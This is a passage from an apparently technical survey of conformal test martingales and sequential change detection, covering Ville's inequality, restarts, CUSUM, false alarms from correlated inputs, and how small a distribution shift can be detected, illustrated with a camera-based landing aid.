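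*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that a monitor can't both have a finite average run length (the average time until a false alarm) and keep its probability of ever raising a false alarm below 100%. If that probability is below 100%, the monitor has some chance of running forever without a false alarm, so the average is infinite.

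A monitor can also have a long average run length and still alarm early much of the time. One that alarms on the first input half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 inputs, has an average run length of about 10,000.

### Splitting an error budget

The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error equally among the windows. If the total allowed error is 5% across 100 windows, each test is allowed 0.05%. For windows of 100 inputs, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.136 to 0.204, so the monitor misses many shifts it would have detected before. Keeping the threshold at 0.136 would require windows of about 225 inputs.

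If the stream has no end date, the shares must shrink. For example, window *k* can get 5%/(k(k+1)), because these shares add up to 5% over all windows. Window 1,000 then gets about one in 20 million, and its threshold is 0.296. Clinical trials use a more refined version called *alpha spending*, where statisticians fix in advance how the total error may grow over time and compute the thresholds from a model.

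Testing each window separately also fails to combine evidence across windows. Ten consecutive windows with a p-value of 0.01 would together be overwhelming evidence of a shift, but none would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.0005.

### Building a test martingale

A test martingale accumulates evidence across inputs. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes it as the capital of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each new p-value, at odds that are fair if the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Large gains are therefore unlikely if the null hypothesis is true.

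A *betting function* f(p) gives the factor by which a p-value of *p* multiplies the capital. It must never be negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 must be 1. A classic choice is

f(p) = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

The area under this curve is 1, so the bet is fair. With κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by about 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.49. A p-value of 0.18 leaves the evidence unchanged. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 7.5, then 57, then 428. If a p-value of 0.5 follows, the evidence falls to 208.

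A smaller κ puts more of the stake on extremely small p-values. The best κ depends on the shift, which is unknown in advance, but the gambler can divide the initial capital among several values of κ. The total capital is still a test martingale because the bets for each κ are fair.

### Ville's inequality

Under the null hypothesis, the probability that a test martingale ever reaches a level *b* is at most 1/*b* (*Ville's inequality*). An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how long the stream is or how often anyone looks at it.

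To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, or after *N* inputs if that hasn't happened. No stopping rule of this kind makes a fair game profitable, so the average capital at the stop is still 1. Let *q* be the probability that the gambler has reached 100 by then. The streams where this happens contribute at least 100*q* to the average, and the rest contribute at least 0 because the capital is never negative. So 100*q* is at most 1, and *q* is at most 1%. This bound holds for every *N*, so it also holds for an endless stream.

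### Sharper thresholds

The argument ignores two amounts of capital: the excess when the martingale jumps past the threshold, and whatever remains in streams that haven't reached it. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an exact equation by including them. For a fair game with threshold *b* and horizon *N*,

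1 = b × P(alarm by N) + average excess + average capital remaining below b.

Streams that don't count toward a term contribute zero to it. A further term covers games that lose money on average.

They measured the three terms for the *Simple Jumper*, a standard martingale that divides its capital among a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, and keeps moving a little between them. Ville's inequality gives a threshold of 20 for a 5% limit on the false-alarm probability. In a million simulated streams of 200 inputs without a shift, the terms were 0.506, 0.065 and 0.429. Dividing the first term by the threshold gives a false-alarm probability of about 2.5%, half the limit.

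The threshold can be lower if the designer decides in advance how many inputs to monitor. It was 11.2 for 200 inputs and 17.7 for 2,000. With no limit on the number of inputs, it was about 17.8, modestly below 20. If monitoring continues past input 200 with a threshold of 11.2, the false-alarm probability can rise above 5%. The three lower thresholds are simulation estimates and carry some error.

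The gain in power can be worthwhile. In another example, de la Peña and colleagues tested whether a coin comes up heads 60% of the time rather than 50%. With a horizon of 150 tosses, the threshold fell from 20 to 13.2 and the power rose from 64% to 71%.

In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) remove the simulation error from the guarantee. For example, they simulate 999 streams without a shift, record the martingale's highest value in each, and use the 950th smallest as the threshold. This works like a conformal p-value with a whole stream in place of a single input, so the probability of a false alarm within the horizon is at most 5%, even accounting for the randomness of the simulation.

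### A growing reference

All of this requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones. One way to ensure this is to rank each new score among all the scores so far, including itself, and break ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the newest score's rank doesn't depend on the order of the earlier scores. The p-values are then exactly independent and uniform, so Ville's inequality applies without correction. A stream without a shift is also easy to simulate, by using uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 as the p-values.

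However, a growing reference absorbs the shift it is supposed to detect. Let θ be the probability that a score from the old context is larger than one from the new context. Ding and colleagues show that if the change comes after τ inputs, the average p-value of the k-th input after it is

½ + [τ/(τ + k)](θ − ½).

Suppose θ is 0.1 and the change comes after 1,000 inputs. The average p-value first drops from 0.5 to about 0.1. It then rises to 0.3 after 1,000 inputs from the new context and to 0.46 after 9,000, because those inputs make up a growing share of the reference. Slow drift is even harder to detect, as it is when a team keeps refreshing its calibration sample.

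If a shift is present from the start, the stream is exchangeable, so a martingale that tests for exchangeability cannot detect the shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) showed this by simulating changes in class frequencies. Even when the shift came slightly later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a change that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

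A test whose reference sample grows with the stream checks whether the stream is consistent with itself, not whether it matches the certified context. Operators can improve the test by putting the calibration sample at the start of the stream, so that a shift on the first day breaks exchangeability. However, the shifted data still enters the reference over time.

### A frozen reference

The alternative is to rank every input against the same certified calibration sample. New inputs never enter this sample, so drift can't change it. But the p-values all share the sample's random error. If it contains too few dim images, dim images will get small p-values for as long as the monitor runs. A gambler who learns from past p-values will eventually find this error and profit from it, causing a false alarm even though the context hasn't changed.

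Early monitors for *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls physical machinery, already used frozen references. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos tested one in simulations of an emergency braking system and a self-driving car. For each camera image, the monitor drew several reconstructions from a generative model, ranked their errors against a calibration set to get p-values, and combined these in a martingale. The p-values shared a calibration set, so Ville's inequality did not strictly apply.

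Some recent monitors have the same gap. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) ranks scores against 500 frozen reference scores and states that it does not prove the condition Ville's inequality requires. In its tests on four classifiers, at most 1% of streams without a shift raised a false alarm, but this result covers only the stream lengths tested. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) also describes the frozen-reference martingales in its demonstration as illustrative.

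#### Correcting the odds

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve this problem by working out what the fair odds are. The *n* calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the t-th new score falls in slot *j*, given the slots of all earlier ones, is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in slot j) / (n + t).

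Four calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into five slots, and the first new score falls in the top slot with probability 1/5. If it does, the second falls there with probability 2/6, because the first result suggests that the slot is wide. If the payout for a second bet on the top slot were still based on 1/5, the gambler would be paid too much.

The correction matters for realistic sample sizes too. With 999 calibration scores, a new score has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten slots. If 10 of the first 100 inputs land there, the fair probability for the next one rises to 20/1,100, or 1.8%. Betting at these odds gives a true test martingale, so Ville's inequality holds for any calibration size. As with ordinary conformal p-values, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples.

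Kuang and Xia tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of severe artificial damage. The score measured how uncertain a classifier was about each image. The table gives the number of damaged images needed for 80% of trials to raise an alarm, with a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The last column gives results for an earlier method by Shaer and colleagues, which also freezes the reference but uses a wide safety margin to allow for calibration error.

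| Calibration images | Corrected odds | Growing reference | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 calibration values and simulated shifts in the mean, the differences were smaller. Corrected odds needed 10% to 23% fewer inputs than the safety margin, and 11% to 42% fewer than the growing reference.

However, correct odds bring back some of the dilution, because they adapt to the stream, including any shift in it. If the context is wrong from the start, the average payoff falls to about half once the stream is as long as the calibration sample.

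A small calibration sample also limits how well any method can detect a shift, because even an endless stream provides data only about the new context, not the reference. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, the shift moves their mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, and there are 100 calibration scores. Kuang and Xia's bound then implies that a monitor whose false alarm probability is at most 5% for every possible reference distribution has at most a 26% chance of detecting the shift, however long it runs.

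They also prove that a distribution-free monitor has no useful power if it must meet the 5% limit for every calibration sample. The corrected p-values of Bates and colleagues avoid this because their guarantee is allowed to fail for a small share of calibration samples.

### Old quiet evidence and restarts

Under the null hypothesis, a test martingale has an average value of 1 across streams, but this is because a few streams have large gains. In a typical stream, the martingale shrinks. With κ = 0.3, it falls by about 40% per input, so after 1,000 inputs it is around 10^−219. If the context then changes, the martingale needs about 250 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 100, whereas three would have been enough at the start.

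Restarts solve this by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers, who each wait until a different input to start betting. The gambler who starts at the change has no old losses to recover. With equal shares over 10,000 possible starts, that gambler needs to multiply its share by 1,000,000 for the total to pass 100, which takes seven p-values of 0.01 in a row. The total is still a test martingale, so Ville's inequality holds. If the stream has no end date, later starts get smaller shares.

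Older procedures from industrial quality control solve the same problem but give a different guarantee. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, looks at the largest growth in evidence since any earlier point. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up the growth since every earlier point. For a fixed betting function, each needs only one stored number, updated as follows, with C and R starting at 0:

CUSUM: C_n = max(C_{n−1}, 1) × f(p_n)

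Shiryaev–Roberts: R_n = (R_{n−1} + 1) × f(p_n)

CUSUM discards old losses by resetting its statistic to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new gambler starts betting with 1 unit of capital at every input, and the statistic R is the gamblers' total capital. Under the null hypothesis the bets are fair, so R grows by exactly 1 per input on average. If the alarm threshold is γ, R is at least γ at the alarm, so the average time to a false alarm is at least γ inputs. The CUSUM statistic is never larger than R, so at the same threshold CUSUM can't alarm earlier and has the same guarantee.

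| Procedure | Evidence it uses | Guarantee with a threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single martingale | Growth since the start | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Weighted restarts | Weighted sum of growth since each possible start | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| CUSUM | Largest growth since any earlier point | At least 100 inputs on average before a false alarm |
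| Shiryaev–Roberts | Sum of growth since every earlier point | At least 100 inputs on average before a false alarm |

The same threshold therefore means something very different in the two halves of the table. An operator with 100 landings a day who accepts one false alarm a year should set γ to 36,500. With κ = 0.3, CUSUM then alarms after at most six consecutive p-values of 0.01. The probability of a false alarm within the first *m* inputs is at most m/γ, which is 1.9% for the first week.

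These guarantees hold if the reference grows, or if it is frozen and the odds are corrected, because each bet is then fair given the past. They don't automatically hold for a frozen reference with ordinary p-values.

Restarting the bets helps the gambler learn faster, but it doesn't remove post-change inputs from a growing reference. Ding and colleagues study gamblers who estimate the distribution of p-values from past ones. If a change occurs at input 950, then fifty inputs later a gambler who uses the full history sees only 5% of the average signal available to one who started at the change. Restarting takes more computing time because the monitor has to update every gambler who has already started. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a frozen reference and combines restarts with a betting rule that has no settings to tune. In its experiments,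 detection delay depended much less on the length of the period before the change than it did with earlier methods.

### How fast detection can be

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved how much restarts can shorten the detection delay. In one of their examples, the delay of an ordinary conformal martingale grows in proportion to the number of inputs before the change. If the change comes after 10,000 inputs and there has been no alarm yet, the monitor almost certainly needs about 900 more inputs to raise one, even though its betting function matches the new distribution.

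Using several betting functions doesn't solve this. Suppose a gambler divides the capital between a cautious bet on small p-values and a bold bet on large ones. Both lose money while the context is unchanged, but the bold bet loses faster, so nearly all the remaining capital ends up on small p-values. If the shift then produces large p-values, most of the capital is on the wrong bet. Taking CUSUM ratios of the total capital leaves this division unchanged, so the delay can still be long. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead restart the whole set of bets with the original division.

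Their restarted methods, which also learn the score from the data, have a delay of about

ln(T)/D with a limit on the probability of ever alarming, and
ln(γ)/D with an average run length of γ,

where T is the number of inputs before the change. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one new input would give an observer who knew both distributions. For a shift of 1.2 standard deviations in a bell curve, D is 0.72. Both formulas then give a delay of about 13 inputs when T or γ is 10,000.

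They also prove that no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee can do better in the long run, even though theirs assumes nothing about the two distributions. This result describes the limit as the change comes later and later in the stream, so the formulas are only a rough guide for short streams. If the change comes early and the growing reference absorbs it, no detector can be optimal in this sense. A fixed score that loses information about the shift also makes the detection delay longer.

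In a simulation with a fixed score and a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting the test cut the median detection delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest in the stream. The comparison limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

### New betting functions

A test that bets on small p-values loses evidence if the shift makes the scores look more ordinary. This can happen with Sun and Lampert's frozen camera, which keeps sending the same image. If that image has a p-value of 0.46, the bet with κ = 0.3 roughly halves the evidence each time the image repeats.

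A gambler who learns from earlier p-values does much better. Ding and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins and bet more on bins that have come up often. Suppose there are ten bins, the betting starts when the camera freezes, and every p-value falls in the same bin. The evidence after each of the first five copies is then 1, 2.5, 8.9, 39 and 195, so it would pass 100 at the fifth copy. With more bins, the gambler can detect finer patterns but takes longer to learn them.

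The Simple Jumper uses straight-line betting functions, 1 + ε(p − ½), so it detects changes only in the average p-value. Suppose a camera fault makes some images much too bright and others much too dark. If the score is brightness, the p-values gather near 0 and 1, but their average stays at ½ and the Simple Jumper gains nothing. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the straight lines with *Legendre polynomials*, a standard family of curves. The second-degree version can use the bet

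f(p) = 1 + (6p² − 6p + 1).

This multiplies the evidence by about 1.7 for a p-value of 0.05 or 0.95, and by 0.5 for a p-value of 0.5. Higher degrees detect other changes in shape, such as skewness. Combining several degrees in one bet takes a lot of computation, because the monitor has to track every combination of stakes. Five possible stakes for each of four degrees make 625 combinations. Hallberg Szabadváry's approximation treats the degrees separately and tracks only 20 stakes.

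For their corrected odds, Kuang and Xia have a similar bet based on how far each score is from the middle of the reference. They tested it on three shifts that changed the spread or tails of a bell curve but left it symmetric. It detected nearly all of them within 1,000 inputs, while bets on the average rank detected almost none. Splitting the capital equally between the two kinds of bet worked for both kinds of shift, and at most doubled the evidence needed from the better bet.

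### Finding when the change happened

After an alarm, the operator needs to know which landings to review. The time of the alarm isn't enough, because the alarm comes some time after the change. In *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) compute a set of plausible change times from the same kind of evidence.

To estimate when the context changed, one method considers every input up to the alarm as a possible start of the new context. If the true change came after the candidate, the inputs from the candidate to the alarm come from both contexts, so a conformal martingale run on them tends to grow. If the change came before the candidate, the inputs before the candidate come from both contexts, and a martingale run backwards through them tends to grow. The method keeps the candidates for which neither martingale is too large.

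If the alarm came after a real change, the set contains the true time of the change with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. The method works with any detector that can be rerun on other data and requires only that the inputs be exchangeable within the old context and within the new one. The operator can review all landings since the earliest time in the set and use those after the latest time as data from the new context.

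## False alarms in deployment

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that normal inputs are exchangeable with the calibration sample. Real inputs often violate this assumption even when the system is still within its certified operating context. A monitor with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can then raise an alarm almost every time it runs, however large its calibration sample is.

### Correlated inputs

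Suppose the landing aid's monitor tests 100 video frames, ten from each of ten unrelated landings, and all ten frames from a landing have the same score. The batch then contains only ten different values, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the same as it would be for ten independent images. The correct threshold at the 5% level is 0.409, but an engineer who treats all 100 frames as independent would use 0.134. The table shows how often that mistake causes an alarm on a normal batch.

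| Landings in a batch of 100 frames | Correct threshold | False-alarm rate at 0.134 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.134 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.294 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.409 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.563 | over 99.9% |

Correlation between scores is usually less extreme than exact repetition. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by 10% with each further frame of separation, the average of 100 scores varies about as much as the average of six independent ones. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011) showed in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations* that dependence also reduces the effective number of observations in KS and Cramér–von Mises tests. The correct threshold depends on how scores are related at every time lag, so no single table of thresholds works for all streams.

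Tests on a stream have the same problem. Suppose an airport has 100 landings a day, the monitor reads ten frames from each, and the CUSUM threshold is 365,000. If the frames were independent, this would guarantee an average of at least a year before a false alarm. With the betting function from the last section and κ = 0.3, seven p-values of 0.01 in a row pass the threshold. About one normal landing in 100 has a p-value that small, and all ten of its frames share it, so the monitor raises about one false alarm a day.

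### Daily and seasonal cycles

Taking one image per landing removes the near-duplicates, but neighbouring landings still share the same light and weather. Suppose the score is brightness, half of the reference images come from mornings, and every morning image is darker than every afternoon image. In a batch of 100 morning landings, all the transformed scores lie between 0 and 0.5, so the KS statistic is at least 0.5. The monitor therefore alarms every morning, even though the inputs over the whole day match the reference distribution. Seasons cause the same problem over a year, and a changing mix of harmless requests to a language model's safety classifier can cause it too.

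More data makes false alarms more common, because a larger batch reveals smaller differences. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tests of whether a coding service really runs the language model it advertises. An honest provider may change permitted settings, for example by switching off the model's reasoning mode. Tests that compared services only with the default settings, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 86.8% of honest services, depending on the model. In one series of tests, the average rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% with four times as much data.

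A wider threshold isn't always a solution. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in a classifier's errors. With thresholds set on shuffled data, the false-alarm rate was 68% to 99% on two real data streams in their original order. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the methods with almost no power. Correlation explained only part of the problem, and the rest came from real changes in the inputs within each class.

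### Han and Qu's forecasting streams

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) measures how a test martingale behaves on real data. It uses three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5), each of which predicts the next 96 values of a series. The models stay fixed while a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive, learns to correct their forecasts. The data are five public streams: two from electricity transformers and one each from weather, electricity use and road traffic. The test portions are 12,922 to 52,117 steps long.

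The score at each step is the sum of the 96 squared forecast errors, each scaled by its expected size. The monitor ranks this score among the previous 250 to get a p-value, then bets with 19 values of κ from 0.05 to 0.95. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. This threshold would limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5% if Ville's inequality applied. An alarm resets the evidence to 1 and makes the filter adapt faster for the next 50 steps.

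Han and Qu settled the experiment's design before running it. They tested the full monitor, a version whose alarms did not speed up adaptation, and a version that replaced the Kalman filter with a different learning method. They ran each on five streams with three models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs on clean data, to which they had added no errors.

All 135 runs raised an alarm, whereas Ville's inequality implies that at most about seven would be expected to. Half of the runs raised their first alarm within 460 steps, and each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The runs share five data streams, and the seeds change only details such as random tie-breaking, so the runs are not 135 independent pieces of evidence.

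Han and Qu tested whether the monitor itself caused the alarms by running it on independent synthetic scores, which are exchangeable. At most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm in any test, even at the longest stream length. The sliding window of 250 scores has no proven guarantee, but it evidently did not cause the alarms on real data by itself. Switching to CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts did not help either. On the saved p-values, both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

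Real streams can drift, so some of these alarms may have been correct. Han and Qu also ran the whole system on synthetic data made of a smooth pattern plus independent noise, with no drift. Each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms. They concluded that the alarms occurred because the forecasting system's scores are not exchangeable. One obvious source of dependence is that the targets of successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values.

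The alarms also made errors larger. During a disturbance in the weather stream, the monitor alarmed every five to ten steps, which kept the filter in its fast-adaptation mode. With TimesFM 2.5, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that the researchers' safety check ended the runs.

### When a system produces its own scores

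A system's actions can affect its monitor's later inputs. If an alarm leads to a go-around, the camera soon records the same runway in the same weather, so a second false alarm is likely. A system that keeps learning also changes the function that computes the score, which breaks the rule that engineers must fix that function before they look at the data under test.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in the same forecasting system. In the drift-free simulation, the main cause was the filter's estimate of how large its errors normally are. As the filter learned this value, the average score rose from about 90 to 96, so each new score was larger than most of the previous 250 and got a small p-value. Eleven versions of the system that learned the value alarmed in all 60 runs, while eight that held it fixed alarmed in one to three. A longer learning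 period before monitoring also stopped the alarms.

On the real streams, however, all 45 runs still raised an alarm when the value was fixed, so the researchers tested the effect of overlapping targets. They compared independent noise at each step with a single noise path cut into overlapping stretches of 96 values. Each score had the same distribution in both cases and used the true error size, so no learning was involved. For a standard martingale with a growing reference, overlap increased the number of runs that raised an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

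The scores are not exchangeable, because exchangeability requires every pair of scores to have the same joint distribution, however far apart they are. Each score is a sum of 96 terms, and each step replaces only one of them. Scores *k* steps apart share 96 − *k* terms, so their correlation is (96 − *k*)/96. This is about 0.99 for neighbouring scores and zero for scores at least 96 steps apart.

Neither cause fully explains the real streams. Without the filter, the forecasting models' errors also triggered an alarm in all 45 runs when scaled by their size in the training data. Real forecast errors are correlated before any adaptation begins. A frozen landing aid could therefore have the same problem, even though freezing removes the effects of learning.

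Learning can also hide a real shift. When the researchers introduced a lasting change, the filter adapted to it within 96 steps, but the frozen models' errors stayed high. A detector on the frozen models' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 matching runs without the change. The same detector on the filter's errors detected the change in none of its 45 runs. A monitor for a learning system should therefore compute its scores with a frozen copy of the model.

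### A bound on the extra false alarms

The argument that bounded the failure rate in a new context also limits how much a wrong assumption can raise the false-alarm rate. Let M be the distribution that the test assumes for the whole sequence of inputs, and N the true distribution of that sequence in normal operation. The event "the monitor alarms" has probability at most α under M, and its probability under N is higher by at most the total variation distance, so

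N(alarm) ≤ α + TV(N, M).

The distance is between distributions of whole sequences, including the order of inputs, so two streams can be far apart even when each single input has the same distribution in both. In the example with ten identical frames per landing, the distance is 1, because independent continuous scores have no chance of repeating exactly. The bound is then useless, but the actual false-alarm rate of 98% is not far below it.

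For a longer stream, the distance can grow with each input. Let ε_t be the largest total variation distance, over all possible earlier inputs, between the true and assumed distributions of input *t*. If we turn the assumed stream into the true one by replacing the distribution of one input at a time, each replacement changes the probability of an alarm by at most ε_t. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α plus the sum of the ε_t.

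A language model chooses each *token*, a word or part of a word, at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far. If the auditor knows this distribution, a randomised probability integral transform turns the tokens into independent uniform numbers. Small numerical differences between the provider's computer and the auditor's can shift the distribution by up to ε_t at token t. Lu and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate of any uniformity test is then at most its nominal rate α plus the sum of the ε_t.

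With a difference of 0.01% per step, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% can rise to at most 6% over 100 steps. After 9,500 steps, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. The bound depends only on the data the monitor uses, so using fewer, more widely spaced inputs can make it smaller.

### Thinning

*Thinning* means testing only some of the inputs, such as one frame per landing. If the scores are dependent only because of overlap, and only every 96th score is kept, the remaining scores are independent. Han and colleagues proved that Ville's inequality then applies.

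On the real streams, thinning reduced the number of runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 11 of 45. Most of this reduction came from running 1/96 as many tests, since the rate fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 alarms per thousand scores. Thinning helped more when equal numbers of saved scores were compared, with alarms in about 3% of cases for widely spaced scores and 63% for consecutive scores. On the weather stream, widely spaced scores still triggered an alarm in 13% of cases.

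Thinning also delays detection. If a shift takes 13 scores to detect, using only every 96th score stretches the delay to about 1,250 steps. Thinning doesn't remove long cycles either. Using one image a day, taken at noon, removes the daily cycle, but the scores still vary with the seasons.

### Shuffling whole blocks

Shuffling whole approaches instead of single images is a form of *block permutation*. Longer blocks can also account for cycles. For example, shuffling whole weeks of landings preserves the difference between weekdays and weekends. The test is exact if the weeks are exchangeable.

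Shuffling whole weeks makes the effective sample much smaller. With 19 calibration weeks, the smallest possible p-value for a new week is 5%. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires 99 calibration weeks, or almost two years of data, however many landings each week contains. Winter weeks also still differ from summer weeks. Shuffling whole years would solve that, but a 1% test would require 99 years of calibration data.

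### Conditioning on known context

An operator who knows the time of day can compare morning landings with just the morning calibration images. The false-alarm guarantee then requires exchangeability only within each time slot. Lu and colleagues proved a similar result for services that reveal which mode they are in, for example by charging for hidden reasoning. The auditor can compare such a service with just the permitted settings that match its mode and still keep the guarantee.

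Splitting the calibration data leaves fewer inputs for each comparison. If 1,000 images are divided evenly among 24 hours, each hour has about 42, and the smallest conformal p-value is 1/43, or 2.3%. A single-image test with a 1% false-alarm rate could therefore never raise an alarm. Splitting by month as well would leave three or four images per group.

The monitor also can no longer detect changes in the mix of contexts. If an airline moves most of its flights to dusk, the images at each hour may still match the reference for that hour while the average failure rate rises. The operator therefore has to check separately how often each context occurs. The time should come from a clock, because a monitor that infers it from the image could classify a dirty lens as dusk.

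When the context is unknown, the monitor can compare the inputs with every permitted context and raise an alarm only if none fits. Lu and colleagues used this approach to reduce the false alarm rate to between 0% and 7.1%, depending on the model. However, a real shift might match any context added to the list, so a longer list can only lower the test's best achievable power.

### Simulating normal streams

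Engineers can also find a threshold by running the monitor on many streams without a shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news article. It simulated 200 streams without a shift for each detector and set the detector's threshold so that at most 5% of those streams caused an alarm. The detectors included CUSUM, a KS test on a moving window, and a chi-square test on the predicted classes.

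False-alarm rates on fresh normal streams were between 2% and 10%, depending on the detector and the model. The researchers describe their calibration as somewhat optimistic. Even with a perfect simulation, the false-alarm rate of a threshold based on 200 streams would vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

Simulated streams made by drawing stored inputs at random have no correlation over time and no cycles, so an alarm threshold set on them can fail badly on real data. Replaying recorded operation preserves both but requires long records. To limit the probability of a false alarm within a month to 5%, an operator needs records of at least 19 separate normal months, and those months must be exchangeable with future ones.

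A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms may also be too high to detect real shifts. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several standard drift detectors to raise no alarms on simulated normal streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, met this goal only at a threshold so high that it missed every shift in one benchmark. Two other detectors raised false alarms at every setting tried.

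### How many alarms are real

When shifts are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor meets its specified false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per window and a power of 80%, and one window in 1,000 contains a shift. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a shift. The monitor detects 80 of them and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 windows, so about 7% of its 1,079 alarms are real. If correlation raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the share of real alarms falls below 1%.

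*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes how frequent alerts can lead engineers to ignore or disable monitoring. In its simulated 30-day cycles, the *population stability index*, a common measure of the difference between two histograms, raised frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 inputs.

An operator can wait for a second window to confirm an alarm before acting. If the shift lasts and the two results are independent, the monitor confirms 64 of the 100 shifts and only about 10 false alarms, so about 86% of confirmed alarms are real. But consecutive windows often have the same weather. If half of the false alarms repeat for that reason, about 500 pass the second check, and only 11% of confirmed alarms are real.

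## How small a shift can be detected

The last calculation assumed that a monitor detects 80% of shifts. A monitor that has checked only a few inputs can detect far fewer, and can miss a shift large enough to invalidate the certificate.

### A new source of inputs

Suppose a fraction δ of the landing aid's images now comes from a new source, such as an airport with an unfamiliar kind of runway, while the other images still follow the reference distribution. The score is reconstruction error, and every image from the new source scores higher than every reference image.

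At the highest reference score, the reference cumulative distribution function equals 1 and the current one equals 1 − δ. The gap there is δ, and no other gap is larger, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the score distributions is δ. In this example, δ is also the total variation distance between the input distributions.

The KS statistic for a batch of *m* images is at least the share of new-airport images in the batch, and the monitor alarms when the statistic exceeds √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). By chance, the share in the batch can be lower than δ. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard bound on averages, limits the probability that it falls short by *t* or more to exp(−2mt²). This is 10% when t = √(ln(10)/(2m)), so the power is at least 90% if

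δ ≥ √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) + √(ln(10)/(2m)).

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, detection takes about 5.9/δ² inputs, or 590 for δ = 10% and 59,000 for δ = 1%. These estimates are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for more variance than a small proportion has. A normal approximation gives about 300 and 22,000.

The calculation also assumes that the reference distribution is known exactly. With *n* calibration scores, the two-sample threshold never falls below about 1.36/√n, however many new images arrive. A KS distance of 1% can exceed the threshold only if *n* is more than about 18,000.

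### Counting inputs in a rare tail

An engineer who expects new sources to produce high scores can use a simpler test that counts the images scoring in the top 0.1% of the reference distribution. In a batch of 354 reference images, the expected count is 0.35, and the probability of two or more is just under 5%. If 1% of the images come from the new airport and all of those score in the top 0.1%, the expected count rises to 3.9, and two or more appear 90% of the time. This test needs 354 images, compared with 59,000 under the KS bound.

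The KS threshold has to allow for random gaps anywhere in the distribution, including the middle, where they are largest. The tail contains almost no ordinary images, so a few new ones stand out there.

Even an ideal test needs a minimum number of inputs. A batch that happens to contain no images from the new source is the same as a reference batch, so the monitor alarms on it with probability at most α. Reaching 90% power at a 5% false-alarm rate therefore takes at least about 2.25/δ inputs. The table compares the three numbers for a system with a certified failure rate of 0.1%. The last column gives the failure rate if the system fails on every input from the new source.

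| Share from new source | KS test | Count in top 0.1% | Minimum for any test | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | 22 | 22 | 10.1% |
| 1% | 59,000 | 354 | 224 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 5,900,000 | 13,000 | 2,250 | 0.2% |

The tail count works only if the new inputs score in the tail the engineer chose. If the new airport's images all have the median reference score instead, slightly fewer images land in the top 0.1% than before the shift, and the test raises an alarm less than 5% of the time. The KS test still works, but it needs four times as many inputs because the KS distance falls to δ/2.

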